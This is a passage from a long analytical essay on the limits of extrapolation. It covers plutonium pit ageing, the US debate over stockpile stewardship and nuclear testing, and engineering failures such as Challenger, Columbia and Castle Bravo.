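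where E is the energy barrier that atoms must overcome, T is the absolute temperature, and A and R are constants. Raising the temperature from T₁ to T₂ multiplies the rate by exp[(E/R)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)], so doubling E squares the increase. Warming that makes one process 16 times faster makes another with twice the barrier 256 times faster, and one with half the barrier only 4 times faster. No single temperature keeps them all in step.

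Other parts of the warhead age differently. NNSA lists the ageing of high explosives and other organic materials, and the corrosion of uranium and plutonium. A spiked sample stored by itself cannot show what happens if, for example, gas from an ageing plastic corrodes the metal beside it. Similarly, aircraft makers can apply decades of flight loads to an airframe within a few years, but this does not speed up corrosion from salt and moisture.

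### How long the pits will last

In 2006 the laboratories concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years, about 25 to 40 years longer than earlier estimates. Liang (2026) recounts in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* that JASON reviewed their work and found credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years for most types of primary. The other types could reach the same age with straightforward adjustments, according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal*.

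JASON was more cautious in a letter of November 2019, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress. It saw no impending problem but warned that simulations of aged pits might go beyond the range in which they are valid, and that the laboratories had given ageing research too little priority. It also urged the government to resume making pits as quickly as possible, because rebuilding the factories and skills would take so long that some pits would reach 80 years old even in the best case. The Scientific American article objects that the letter contained no new information on lifetimes. NNSA explained that the full study Congress wanted was too large for one summer. The letter supports making new pits as a precaution against uncertainty, but it is not evidence that pits age faster than JASON thought in 2006.

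JASON's 2026 study provides some of the missing evidence. It reports that tests before 2010 found no relevant deterioration in plutonium as old as that in the stockpile, partly because annealing offsets some of the damage. Later tests found some effects in naturally and artificially aged metal, though JASON judges that the stockpile's plutonium is ageing slowly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* argues that ageing does not justify a rush to make new pits. JASON still recommends establishing the capacity to make them in case problems appear later. Its public summary gives no new lifetime in years, and Liang reports that NNSA has withheld the full study.

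Weapon types differ in their margins, and also in their military requirements and operating environments, which can affect how plutonium ages. GAO (2024) therefore considers a separate lifetime assessment necessary for each type. In its 2019 letter, JASON suggested exploring subcritical experiments with both new and aged pits, which would test the effect of age under the temperatures and pressures of an implosion. In 2026, JASON called for experiments with the new Nevada machines before fiscal year 2030 if possible, and no later than 2035.

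## Past nuclear explosions as evidence and what critics say is missing

Experiments with plutonium, lasers and artificially aged metal each reproduce only part of a nuclear explosion. The laboratories check calculations of a whole explosion against results from about 1,030 US nuclear tests conducted between 1945 and 1992. (Eardley and colleagues give a total of nearly 1,200, probably because some tests involved several devices.) Almost all the tested devices were new, while today's warheads are decades old and many contain replacement parts.

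### What the archive contains

Designers ran most of the tests to develop new weapons. Other tests measured how missiles and electronics withstand nuclear radiation. *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (Trachtenberg, 2026) presents a December 2025 debate in which the former Pentagon official Thomas Scheber said that very few tests were meant to provide data for checking simulations of existing warheads. Testing then stopped so abruptly that the laboratories could not plan a final series for that purpose. The physicist David Hafemeister, writing for the American Physical Society in 2007, notes that few tests explicitly checked the reliability of weapons already in the stockpile.

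Each design usually received fewer than ten tests over its development and 20-year service life, according to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987). By the formula for failure-free testing, even ten successes in a row would show only that the probability of failure is below 26%, and only if the tests were a fair sample of the conditions of use. The laboratories also ran yearly "stockpile confidence" tests on production weapons. But according to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, all but two of these used newly made units, so they checked production quality rather than the effects of age.

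The tests also produced less information than one might expect. Miller explains that a nuclear weapon is "optically thick", so little information from inside it reaches the instruments. Scientists could infer the total yield and some other broad features, but rarely why a device had behaved as it did. They had to work that out from simulations and non-nuclear experiments.

Today the laboratories adjust many of their simulations to fit non-nuclear experiments. Hopkins and Sharp report in Issues in Science and Technology that a laboratory accepts such a simulation only if it also agrees with the old nuclear tests of the weapon it models. According to Miller, designers in the testing era often needed a different calibration for each test, even within one family of designs. They now check one simulation against all the tests of a broad category of warheads, often without significant recalibration.

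A designer who can reset four adjustable "knobs" for every test can match almost any single yield. Matching many different tests with one setting is a much stricter check, because it is much harder to do and errors are less likely to cancel out in all of them. But Miller accepts that no single approach to simulation can yet reproduce the whole archive.

### Why critics think the archive is losing its value

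Hopkins and Sharp first point out that the weapons in the stockpile differ from those in the archive. Parts have aged, engineers have replaced some of them, and designers have made deliberate changes, for example to make a weapon easier to manufacture. There may also be changes that nobody has noticed. If a simulation matches a test from 1985, that shows it can describe a device that was new at the time. But they argue that without further tests, nobody can know which of the devices in the archive, if any, still represent today's weapons.

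The differences might not matter if their effects were small. Hopkins and Sharp think somebody needs to demonstrate that they are, because designers had to fit a high yield into a small, light warhead that also met strict safety rules. In such a highly optimised design, a small defect can seriously reduce performance, and it is hard to tell beforehand which small details matter. Scheber recalled that "there is no such thing as a small change to a nuclear warhead" was a common saying at the laboratories in the early 1990s.

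Hopkins and Sharp ask how anyone would know whether a simulation correctly predicted the effects of such changes. They do not claim that such a simulation is impossible to write. Non-nuclear experiments can provide some confidence, but Hopkins and Sharp believe that only a record of correct predictions about real explosions would justify using a simulation instead of a test. The moratorium prevents anyone from building such a record for aged weapons. It also makes the laboratories more dependent on scientific judgement, which they can no longer check against explosions.

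Finally, Hopkins and Sharp argue that without testing, the laboratories' standard of proof inevitably shifts from "decisive, direct evidence of proper performance" to "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance". Defenders of the moratorium often reply that no problem since 1992 has required a nuclear test, but Hopkins and Sharp say this proves little, because some serious problems in the past were discovered only when a weapon performed badly in a nuclear test. They also reject the suggestion that the military could retire any weapon with a suspicious change, because deterioration would then determine what remained in the stockpile. Rebuilding old weapons would avoid the problem of ageing, but when they wrote in 2019 the United States could rebuild only very small numbers.

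The standards did shift, although Hopkins and Sharp make the old standard sound higher than it was. Fewer than ten explosions, mostly of new devices, did not directly show how a weapon would perform in all the conditions it might meet, but they did give designers regular opportunities to find out they were wrong.

In Trachtenberg's debate, Schneider said that no other weapon enters service without extensive testing of the finished product, and that 33 years without nuclear tests had left the United States with its least experienced designers since the late 1940s. In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Schneider (2026) argues that even small explosions would help. He quotes a 1995 JASON study, which found that tests with yields of up to 500 tons would let scientists study how the boost gas in a primary ignites and begins to burn.

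Miller's objection that low-yield tests are poor value concerns the hydronuclear tests of 1958–61. A 500-ton explosion would be more than two million times larger than those, so the objection does not settle Schneider's case. But Miller and colleagues wrote in 1987, when they were arguing for more testing, that they could not reliably extrapolate from an explosion of less than a kiloton to the full performance of a primary. A 500-ton test could therefore check the start of boosting, but designers would still have to calculate the rest. Schneider agrees that such tests are less valuable than high-yield ones.

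### What the laboratories found when testing resumed

Both sides cite the earlier moratorium, which lasted from 1958 to 1961. Seven new designs entered the stockpile during those years. Miller and colleagues report that, when testing resumed, the laboratories realised four of the 24 designs then in the stockpile had problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve.

The W52, a warhead for an army missile, is the clearest case of a bad prediction. In 1959 two accidental explosions at Los Alamos killed six people, and the laboratory had to replace the W52's high explosive with a safer, slightly less energetic one. It could not explode the new version during the testing moratorium, so it relied on hydrodynamic tests and calculations. The designers were so confident in the result that they did not test the warhead as soon as the moratorium ended. The W52 entered the stockpile in April 1962.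 When Los Alamos exploded one, it produced only a fraction of its expected yield, too little for military use. Within three months the laboratory had successfully tested a new design.

Another problem affected seven designs. A W45 tested under aged conditions gave only half its expected yield, and so did an aged B43 bomb. The cause was the radioactive decay of a component that Miller and colleagues do not name. (An obvious candidate is tritium, the radioactive hydrogen used in boosting, half of which decays about every 12 years.) Designers could easily calculate how fast the material decayed, but they had misjudged how the decay would affect the yield. This supports Hopkins and Sharp's point that people can find a change in a weapon without knowing how it will affect performance.

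Miller and colleagues list 15 weapon systems that needed nuclear tests after deployment, or in a few cases just before it, to identify or resolve problems. They calculate that this happened to one-third of all designs introduced since 1958, and that nuclear testing revealed the problem in three-quarters of these cases. Other problems first appeared during routine inspection, as the table shows.

| Warhead | Problem | How it came to light | What happened next |
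|---|---|---|---|
| W52 | New explosive reduced the yield to a fraction of the prediction | Nuclear test | Los Alamos redesigned the weapon and tested it again |
| W45, B43 | Aged weapon gave half the expected yield | Nuclear test | Further tests led to new maintenance procedures |
| W80 | Primary gave only a small fraction of its expected yield in the cold | Nuclear test | Los Alamos changed the design and tested it again |
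| W68, after rebuilding | Yield was lower than predicted | Nuclear test | The laboratory accepted the yield but insisted on strict maintenance |
| W68, before rebuilding | Explosive decomposed and damaged the detonators | Inspection | Engineers rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive |
| W47 | Corroded safety mechanism could not finish arming the weapon | Inspection | A new primary replaced the old one after a nuclear test |
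| W47 | Nuclear material corroded | Inspection | A nuclear test showed how much corrosion was acceptable |

The W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, is good evidence that designers may need tests to develop or repair a weapon, but it does not show that only an explosion can reveal a fault. In the 2025 debate, Schneider cited the finding that a large fraction of these warheads would have been duds as evidence for testing. But engineers discovered the fault by checking the arming mechanism in a sample of warheads, which they could also do today. The moratorium did contribute to the problem. An accident that sets off a weapon's explosive at one point should not cause a nuclear explosion, and without tests Livermore could not develop a primary that was safe in this way by design. It installed a mechanical safety device instead, and the device corroded.

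The W80, a cruise missile warhead, does show this. Just as the weapon was ready for deployment, Los Alamos tested it at the lowest temperature it was supposed to withstand. The primary produced too little energy to ignite the secondary. The laboratory's earlier hydrodynamic tests at the same temperature had found no sign of trouble, and earlier nuclear tests had succeeded. Miller and colleagues write that without the cold nuclear test, the designers would have judged that the weapon worked. In 1987 they still could not reproduce the failure in a simulation based only on the underlying physics.

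Miller and colleagues say designers usually repaired faults without a nuclear test, as they did when parts inside the W58 warhead corroded. But they attribute this success to judgement the designers had gained from years of testing.

### Ray Kidder's reply

Six members of Congress asked that Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, study whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and rebuilding could keep the stockpile reliable. Livermore's director agreed and also asked George Miller for a separate analysis, which Miller wrote with colleagues. The laboratory published both reports in the same year, and they reached opposing conclusions.

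*Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (Kidder, 1987), an abridged version of Kidder's classified study, reviews 14 designs that supporters of testing often cited and concludes that their problems had "little if any relevance" to the 1987 stockpile. Kidder had high confidence in the existing weapons and thought them robust enough that the country could rebuild them without exploding any of the copies. He also recommended a programme to prepare the laboratories for a test ban, including steps to secure the materials needed for rebuilding.

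The list in Miller and colleagues' report gives Kidder considerable support. Seven of the 15 systems had the same problem with radioactive decay, which the laboratories had solved long before. The W47 and W52 also date from around the time of the moratorium. The designers of the W79, an artillery shell, knew when it entered service that it did not meet all its requirements, so its fault was not hidden. Another, unnamed weapon raised a safety concern.

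This leaves four weapons that gave less yield than expected in a test: the W68, the W80, the W84 and the B61. Three of these cases were fairly mild. The W68's yield was still acceptable, a further test showed that the W84 was not close to failure, and the B61 was less sensitive to cold than the W80. The W80 was the only outright failure, but that failure is hard to call irrelevant, since the W80 and the B61 are both still in the stockpile.

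Kidder and his opponents also disagreed about how much testing is enough. Some critics of the laboratories blamed most past faults on weapons that had not been "thoroughly tested". Miller and colleagues replied that no weapon ever is thoroughly tested, because nobody can afford to explode it in every combination of age, temperature and handling. Kidder asked instead whether the stockpile had been "adequately tested". In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, an exchange with J. W. Rosengren, he concluded that the laboratories should identify any weapons in the stockpile that were not thoroughly tested and take corrective action. The W80 fits this approach quite well, because its fault appeared in the first nuclear test at the cold extreme and the laboratories then tested several other designs in the cold.

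The evidence on rebuilding is mixed. When engineers rebuilt the W68, some suppliers had gone out of business, and the ingredients of one organic material changed after only two years, even when refrigerated. The rebuilt weapon gave less yield than predicted, and the laboratory never found out why. Production versions of the W84 also performed worse than expected, only three years after the final development test, and none of the known changes explained the difference. Miller and colleagues concluded that even experienced designers did not know everything they needed to specify. Kidder's view still partly holds, since the rebuilt W68 worked well enough. A weapon with a generous margin can tolerate an unexplained loss, but designers need to know that the margin is large enough.

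### George Miller's defence of stewardship

In 1987 Miller and colleagues predicted that scientific judgement would begin to decay without nuclear tests, perhaps within three to five years, and wrote that computer calculations might never replace testing. Miller also warned Congress against further test limits in 1992, but by November 2025 had concluded that the laboratories had found ways to do without tests. Both positions favoured the programme the laboratories were running at the time, so Miller's reasons matter more than the change of mind.

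Miller gives three main reasons: computers are about ten million times more powerful than they were 30 years ago, experiments provide much better data on materials, and scientists have replaced some of the adjustable parameters in their simulations with measured physics. Designers also ask easier questions now. Before the moratorium they mostly wanted to know whether a new concept would work, whereas now they mostly want to know whether age or a replacement part has affected an old weapon. Miller compares the refurbished weapons to a restored Chevrolet from the 1980s.

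Miller argues that testing never provided certainty either. This is a good answer to the claim that the old tests measured reliability, but a weaker one to the W80 case. A single explosion in the right conditions can reveal, without statistics, a fault that affects every copy of a design.

Miller compares the remaining risks of ageing to the compromises that engineers used to accept in a stockpile confidence test. The laboratories can measure how a material has changed, but they must calculate how the change affects the yield of the complete weapon. In the 1960s, that calculation was wrong for the weapons with the decay problem. Today's simulations are far better, and a repeat of that mistake is much less likely, but old tests of new devices cannot show how much less likely.

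Miller reports that modern simulations have explained many of the anomalies in the archive. Scheber said in the debate that at least one is still unexplained, in which a warhead now in the stockpile failed a test before 1992. The laboratories changed the warhead's design and maintenance, but the moratorium prevented them from testing the repair. Scheber also said that there was concern about a moving part in another weapon, which may have let the military choose between different outputs. The laboratories disabled the part instead of repairing it and testing the result. Scheber has not had access to detailed reliability data for some years, so this information may be out of date.

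Schneider argues that designers cannot make weapons more robust without adding nuclear material, which would make an accident more dangerous. Miller replies that there are other ways to increase the margin and that the laboratories have used them whenever necessary. This is one of the few points on which one of them must be wrong about the engineering, and Miller has direct experience of it. The W88 changes that the National Research Council described also support Miller's view.

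Miller sees overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories, but doubts that a few demonstration tests would cure it, because they would probably succeed and make designers more confident still. The 1987 report gives a reason to agree. Designers at the time predicted the yields of new devices very well because they built generous margins into the first version. Surprises came later, when they reduced the margins, added safety features or tested the weapon in extreme conditions. Testing an old weapon in its worst conditions would therefore teach designers much more than a demonstration in easy ones. For the same reason, Eardley and colleagues' estimate that only 2% of all tests had unexpected results calls for caution, since many of those tests were relatively easy to predict.

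### What testing would cost

Schneider calls stewardship more expensive and less effective than testing. In a passage that Miller quotes, Schneider claims that the cost of operating the National Ignition Facility for one year would pay to assure the safety and effectiveness of the whole stockpile, including restarting tests. Schneider also blames stewardship for refurbishment programmes that cost several times as much as developing the original weapons.

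Miller puts the facility's annual budget at about $400 million. The United States spent $548 million on nuclear testing in 1985, which Miller converts to $1.65 billion in today's money, about four times as much. Stricter regulations would probably raise the cost further. The government's budget for research, testing and engineering on nuclear weapons is $3.28 billion, so a programme on the 1985 scale would take half of it if Congress provided no extra money.

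These figures show that the price of the laser would not cover a return to regular testing, but they do not show what one or two carefully chosen tests would cost. Scheber also objects to the assumption that the money must come from stewardship, because Congress could create a separate fund.

Miller blames the slow and expensive refurbishment programmes on the factories and poor organisation. As evidence, Miller describes joining the team for the B77 bomb in 1974. The first design of the bomb's second stage had not performed as expected, and the team designed, built and successfully tested a completely new one in about four months. The story shows how quickly a well-organised weapons programme could once work. But the four months ended with a nuclear explosion at nearly full yield, so the story is weak evidence that today's delays are unrelated to the lack of testing.

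### New weapons that resemble tested ones

If changes in old warheads make them difficult to certify, the laboratories could build new ones with larger margins. Miller and colleagues noted in 1987 that the country could make its stockpile less dependent on testing if the military accepted larger, heavier weapons. The Reliable Replacement Warhead of the 2000s followed this idea. Its designers wanted a weapon that was easier to make and less sensitive to small defects, and the government intended to add it to the stockpile without a nuclear test.

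The two design laboratories competed for the work. According to the American Physical Society article, Livermore proposed a design that had already been through nuclear testing, while Los Alamos proposed one that had not. The government chose Livermore's. In 2007, JASON reviewed the plan for certifying that design and found that success was not yet assured. The laboratories still had to do more experiments and analysis on how the weapon might fail and how new manufacturing methods might affect it.

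A certifier would need to know how close such a weapon is to the ones in the archive, but the National Academies found no clear way to measure this. Two designs can have the same size, weight and yield and still differ in a detail that matters. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) repeats advice from an earlier report to increase the margins of primaries and to practise "change discipline" when maintaining or rebuilding the nuclear parts. The earlier report warned many times about changing a warhead from its initial configuration. The two recommendations can conflict, because designers often have to change a weapon to increase its margin.

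Congress never funded the replacement warhead to completion, so nobody found out whether the laboratories could have certified it. The question has come up again with the W87-1. Miller says new designs now under consideration differ in some details from tested ones but stay within a well-tested range. He says they raise harder questions than ageing does, but easier ones than an entirely new concept would. In 1987 he and his colleagues were stricter about the original W87, writing that putting a version of it on a different missile would require nuclear tests to certify both the variations and the new production batch. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, similarly called it "nonsense" in 2000 to put redesigned weapons into the stockpile without testing them.

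### What public evidence can settle

The public record is good enough to answer several of the disputed questions. Nuclear tests revealed serious faults that inspection and non-nuclear experiments had missed, as the W80 shows. They never measured reliability statistically, and a regular test programme would cost far more than Schneider suggests. The laboratories have compared their computer codes with many past explosions, contrary to the claim by Robert Monroe, a retired admiral who supports Hopkins and Sharp, that nobody has ever verified the codes. But for most weapons in their present, aged condition, nobody has compared the laboratories' predictions with an explosion.

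Outsiders cannot tell how large the remaining margins are, or whether today's simulations would have predicted the W80's failure. The yearly certifications do not settle either question. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official who supported very small tests in the 1990s, said in the 2025 debate that the country should not test until the annual review finds a need. Hopkins and Sharp object that the review might miss a problem that only a test would reveal. Official statements that no test is necessary cannot answer that objection, because they rely on the same simulations and judgement that Hopkins and Sharp question.

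A review with access to the classified data could make progress without nuclear tests. In *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*, Browne, who directed Los Alamos from 1997 to 2003, proposed that an independent group examine how much confidence stewardship justifies. Browne thinks testing would increase technical confidence but might also lead other countries to test. Browne also writes that if Hopkins and Sharp are right, the country should not ignore their warning. Miller, too, wants Congress or the government to require an extensive external review, and says the last comparable one took place in 1999.

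Such a group could choose past tests that gave surprising results, including the cold test of the W80, and count how many the current simulations reproduce without special adjustment. It could publish that number without revealing how any weapon works. A low number would seriously weaken Miller's case, though a high one would not prove that the simulations are right about aged weapons.

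## Cases in which extrapolation failed

The weapons laboratories discovered their mistakes of 1958–61 in tests, before anyone had to rely on the warheads, but other engineers learned that they had extrapolated too far only when people were already in danger. Official inquiries or later technical analyses show what went wrong in three of these cases.

### Challenger and the cold joints

The space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, built in segments with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. By January 1986 NASA had launched 24 shuttle flights. After some of them, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a ring or leaked past it. Physics Today reported that the boosters' maker, Morton Thiokol, had tested the rings in the laboratory. They sprang back into shape less well at 75°F (24°C) than at warmer temperatures, and hardly at all in the cold.

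On the evening of 27 January, NASA and Thiokol staff discussed whether it was too cold to launch Challenger the next morning. According to *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest joint flown until then. Its managers then reversed the advice, although their engineers still objected. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the written advice or the objections.

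Those who favoured launching inferred that the joints would hold because they had held before, and that temperature made no clear difference. The second inference seemed reasonable only because people were looking at just the flights with damage. Three of those were cold and four were warm, so there was no obvious pattern. According to the commission's findings, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), all three launches below 61°F had damaged rings, compared with four of the 21 at 61°F or above. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is about 2%.

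Challenger launched when the air temperature was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any previous shuttle launch. Hot gas leaked through a joint in the right booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

In a 1989 paper, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate the risk of launching Challenger. They used 23 launches to model how the probability of joint damage varied with temperature, then estimated the risk that a damaged joint would destroy the shuttle. They estimated that a launch at 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger, had at least a 13% probability of catastrophic failure. Waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced this to about 2%. Allowing for uncertainty in the 31°F estimate gave a distribution of possible values with a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%.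 The mean is higher because the distribution includes some much larger risks.

These figures, including the 13%, are also extrapolations rather than measurements, since they assume that the curve keeps its shape 22 degrees below the coldest data. But the launch decision did not require an accurate estimate, because the flight record gave no support for launching in such cold and the laboratory tests gave a physical reason to expect trouble.

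The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, also disputed officials' claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three. Officials based the claim on an earlier flight, in which gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and on an experiment in which a ring failed only when someone cut it to a depth of one full radius. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares this to a bridge whose beams are supposed to carry a load without cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The O-rings were not designed to erode either. Because nobody knew why the depth of erosion varied from flight to flight, nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

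Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, which assumed that its depth rose with the heat to the power of 0.58, an exponent chosen to fit data on a similar material. Feynman points out that some of those data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. Erosion twice as deep as predicted was therefore plausible from the scatter alone, and the unpredictable jet of hot gas added further uncertainty.

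NASA wrongly assumed that surviving a fault made it safe to accept the fault again. Feynman also found this assumption in the certification of the shuttle's main engines, although they worked properly on Challenger's last flight. NASA had started with a civil aviation rule that two sample engines must run without failure for twice the certified time, and a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. After inspectors found cracks at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit for those blades, though half of that would have been closer to the original rule. Officials defended the limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Officials later argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

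### Columbia and the foam

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit Columbia's left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a formula called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) traces it to a 1966 equation for the impact of tiny meteoroids, which engineers later adapted to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

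p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage, L and d are the length and diameter of the projectile, and ρ_P is its density. V is its speed at right angles to the surface, and V* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the strength and density of the tile.

Engineers had checked the Crater formula by firing foam and ice at single tiles. The largest projectile had a volume of 3 cubic inches, because nobody believed that larger debris could hit the shuttle. Within the tested range, the formula usually overestimated the damage, so engineers called it conservative. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's best estimate is that the foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile. The foam's speed and density were within the tested range,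 but its diameter was three times the upper limit.

The Boeing engineers had to extrapolate even the formula's inputs. Their slides from 23 January, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), list the speed V* for projectiles of different sizes. In tests, V* fell from 542 feet per second at 0.11 cubic inches to 208 at 3 cubic inches. For the foam, which they took to be 1,920 cubic inches, the engineers used 33 feet per second, roughly what the trend gives if it continues over a 640-fold increase in volume. The formula's result can also change sharply with the angle of impact. In the slides, a two-degree increase tripled the calculated depth for a similar strike on an earlier flight, from 0.53 to 1.60 inches.

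The Crater formula predicted damage 4.7 inches deep at one location, in tiles less than 3 inches thick. If foam had removed the whole thickness, the heat of re-entry could have burned through the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in the small-projectile tests and because it left out the tile's dense, much stronger bottom layer. Parker and colleagues acknowledged that the impact was "significantly outside" the test data, but concluded that Columbia could return safely, provided that an unfinished analysis of several lost tiles found no problem.

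The front edge of the wing was made of a different material, reinforced carbon, and the engineers had no data on foam hitting it. They used a similar formula that others had calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at any angle above 15 degrees, and on one of its possible paths the foam would have hit the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is softer and less dense than ice, the engineers judged that a panel would survive even at 21 degrees. CAIB reports that some of them were uncomfortable with this judgment, but the team did no further analysis of the edge. Based on the stated dimensions, however, the foam weighed more than 20 times as much as one of the ice cylinders.

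The engineers knew their uncertainty was large and wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to request them. On 1 February Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. The investigators later fired foam blocks weighing about 1.6 pounds (0.7 kilograms) at full-size panels from the wing edge. In June a block travelling at 768 feet per second left a 3-inch crack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foam Test Shows Impact Doomed Columbia* (2003). In July another, at 777 feet per second, punched a hole 16 inches square. Warwick reports that the damage surprised even the testers.

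The accident did not test Crater's prediction for the tiles, because the fatal damage was to the wing edge, though accounts of the accident often blame Crater. In both calculations the formula predicted serious damage, and the engineers discounted the result. They wrongly assumed that the formula would overestimate the damage from a large block of foam, as it had for small or icy projectiles.

### Castle Bravo

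On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. An earlier device, Mike, had yielded 10.4 megatons in 1952, but Bravo used a new kind of fuel containing lithium. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, still the largest of any US test.

*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) rejects the usual explanation, that the designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, the more common form of the element. A fast neutron can split lithium-7 and produce tritium, which is excellent fusion fuel. But when Los Alamos scientists simulated Bravo with modern programs, the lithium-7 reactions contributed little to the yield, and a check at Livermore gave similar results. Physicists did know little about the reaction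 at the time. A paper published on the day of the explosion put its probability at about a seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can occur. By July Los Alamos had an estimate close to today's.

Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in the equations that describe how materials respond to extreme pressure and heat, but they think the real cause may never be fully understood. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it isn't final, but it is much stronger than the evidence for the old explanation. That explanation rested on two facts, that the designers knew little about lithium-7 and that the yield was too high, and on an assumption that the first caused the second.

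Nobody knows whether a wrong parameter or a missing process caused the error in Bravo's yield prediction, although people often use the lithium story to illustrate missing physics. The fallout forecast, however, clearly failed because of missing physics. Better measurements can correct a wrong parameter, but not a missing process.

After the Mike explosion, searchers could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris. Many scientists concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, where it would spread out and lose most of its radioactivity before it came down. *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) describes how forecasters represented Bravo's debris as a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. As safety allowances, they counted fallout over 12 hours instead of 6, included smaller particles than earlier forecasts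 had, and widened the danger area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. With these allowances, they predicted that the inhabited islands nearby would be safe.

The explosion lifted about ten million tons of pulverised coral. Much of it rose into the stratosphere, where the cloud spread to about 100 miles across and the heavier grains immediately began to fall. Within hours fallout reached Rongelap, some 110 miles away, and two other populated atolls, exposing about 665 islanders to excessive doses of radiation. The safety allowances had all concerned debris from the lower column, but most of the fallout came from the stratospheric cloud, which the forecast had not counted as a source.

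Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the forecast would have failed even with a correct yield prediction. A later test in the series, Union, yielded only 7 megatons, but within ten minutes its cloud was 45 miles wide and still growing rapidly. Before Bravo, scientists had also scaled up the fallout pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada. The scaled pattern did not reach the inhabited atolls, even when scientists repeated the calculation with the true yield, although an Air Force officer later claimed that this simple method would have revealed the danger.

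Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency, and they defend the test organisers against several accusations, so their account is not neutral. However, they have good evidence on the source of the fallout. Grains on Rongelap were up to half a millimetre across, too large to stay in the stratosphere for long. After a similar test in May, ships took water samples across the open sea, and the fallout pattern best matched a model in which about 90% of the fallout came from the top of the cloud.

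Kunkle and Ristvet also found that the designers had given 15 megatons as an upper limit before the test. The designers did not expect a yield that high but wanted safety planners to allow for it, so their stated uncertainty covered the unexpectedly high yield. The fallout forecasters also widened their uncertainty, but no wider range for particle size or wind direction could make up for the missing part of the cloud.

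### The bomb that worked without a test

Extrapolation can also succeed. The United States used a uranium bomb against Hiroshima in August 1945 without having exploded one before. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* cites this as evidence that some new warhead designs could be certified without a nuclear test.

The uranium bomb's design made it possible to use the weapon without a full test. It worked like a gun, in which an explosive charge fired one piece of uranium at another so that together they exceeded the critical mass. The designers could test the gun separately with material that would not explode, and they could measure in the laboratory how uranium behaves as it approaches a chain reaction, so only the combination remained untested. Uranium-235 also releases few stray neutrons, so a chain reaction was unlikely to start too early and blow the pieces apart. Plutonium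 releases too many for a gun to be fast enough, so the designers had to crush it evenly from all sides. That process was much harder and less familiar, and they tested the design in New Mexico before it was used against Nagasaki.

The standard for accuracy was also low. The National Academies write that the designers predicted the yield to within a factor of two, which would not be acceptable today. The Bravo prediction was wrong by only slightly more than a factor of two. In 1945 the military needed a very large explosion and could tolerate such an error. The single success was weak evidence that the design was reliable, because by the formula for failure-free testing it showed only that the probability of failure was below 95%. The designers' confidence had to come from separate tests of the parts and from a simple, well-understood connection between them.

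For new warheads, the National Academies recommend choosing designs that fall between two successfully tested ones where possible, and making changes that lead away from conditions where performance is known to drop sharply. They also suggest using past faults and their repairs to check any definition of "close enough" to a tested design. A definition is too loose if it would have counted a weapon that failed as close to one that worked.

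### Why failures cannot give a failure rate

Case reports suit that kind of check because they show how an extrapolation can go wrong, although they cannot show how often this happens. Feynman cites a range safety officer who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets, while NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000. The officer could calculate a failure rate because the records included successful flights. Nobody keeps a similar record of engineering extrapolations, and most of those that succeed attract no attention.

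Some bad extrapolations also go unnoticed. The Columbia accident investigators examined the shuttle's bolt catchers, which hold fragments of the bolts that release the boosters. Spaceflight Now reproduces their finding that NASA had certified the catchers by extrapolating from similar but not identical ones, without testing the actual parts. When the investigators had a few tested, they fell short of the requirement. The catchers had not caused the accident, but without it their weakness might have remained unknown.

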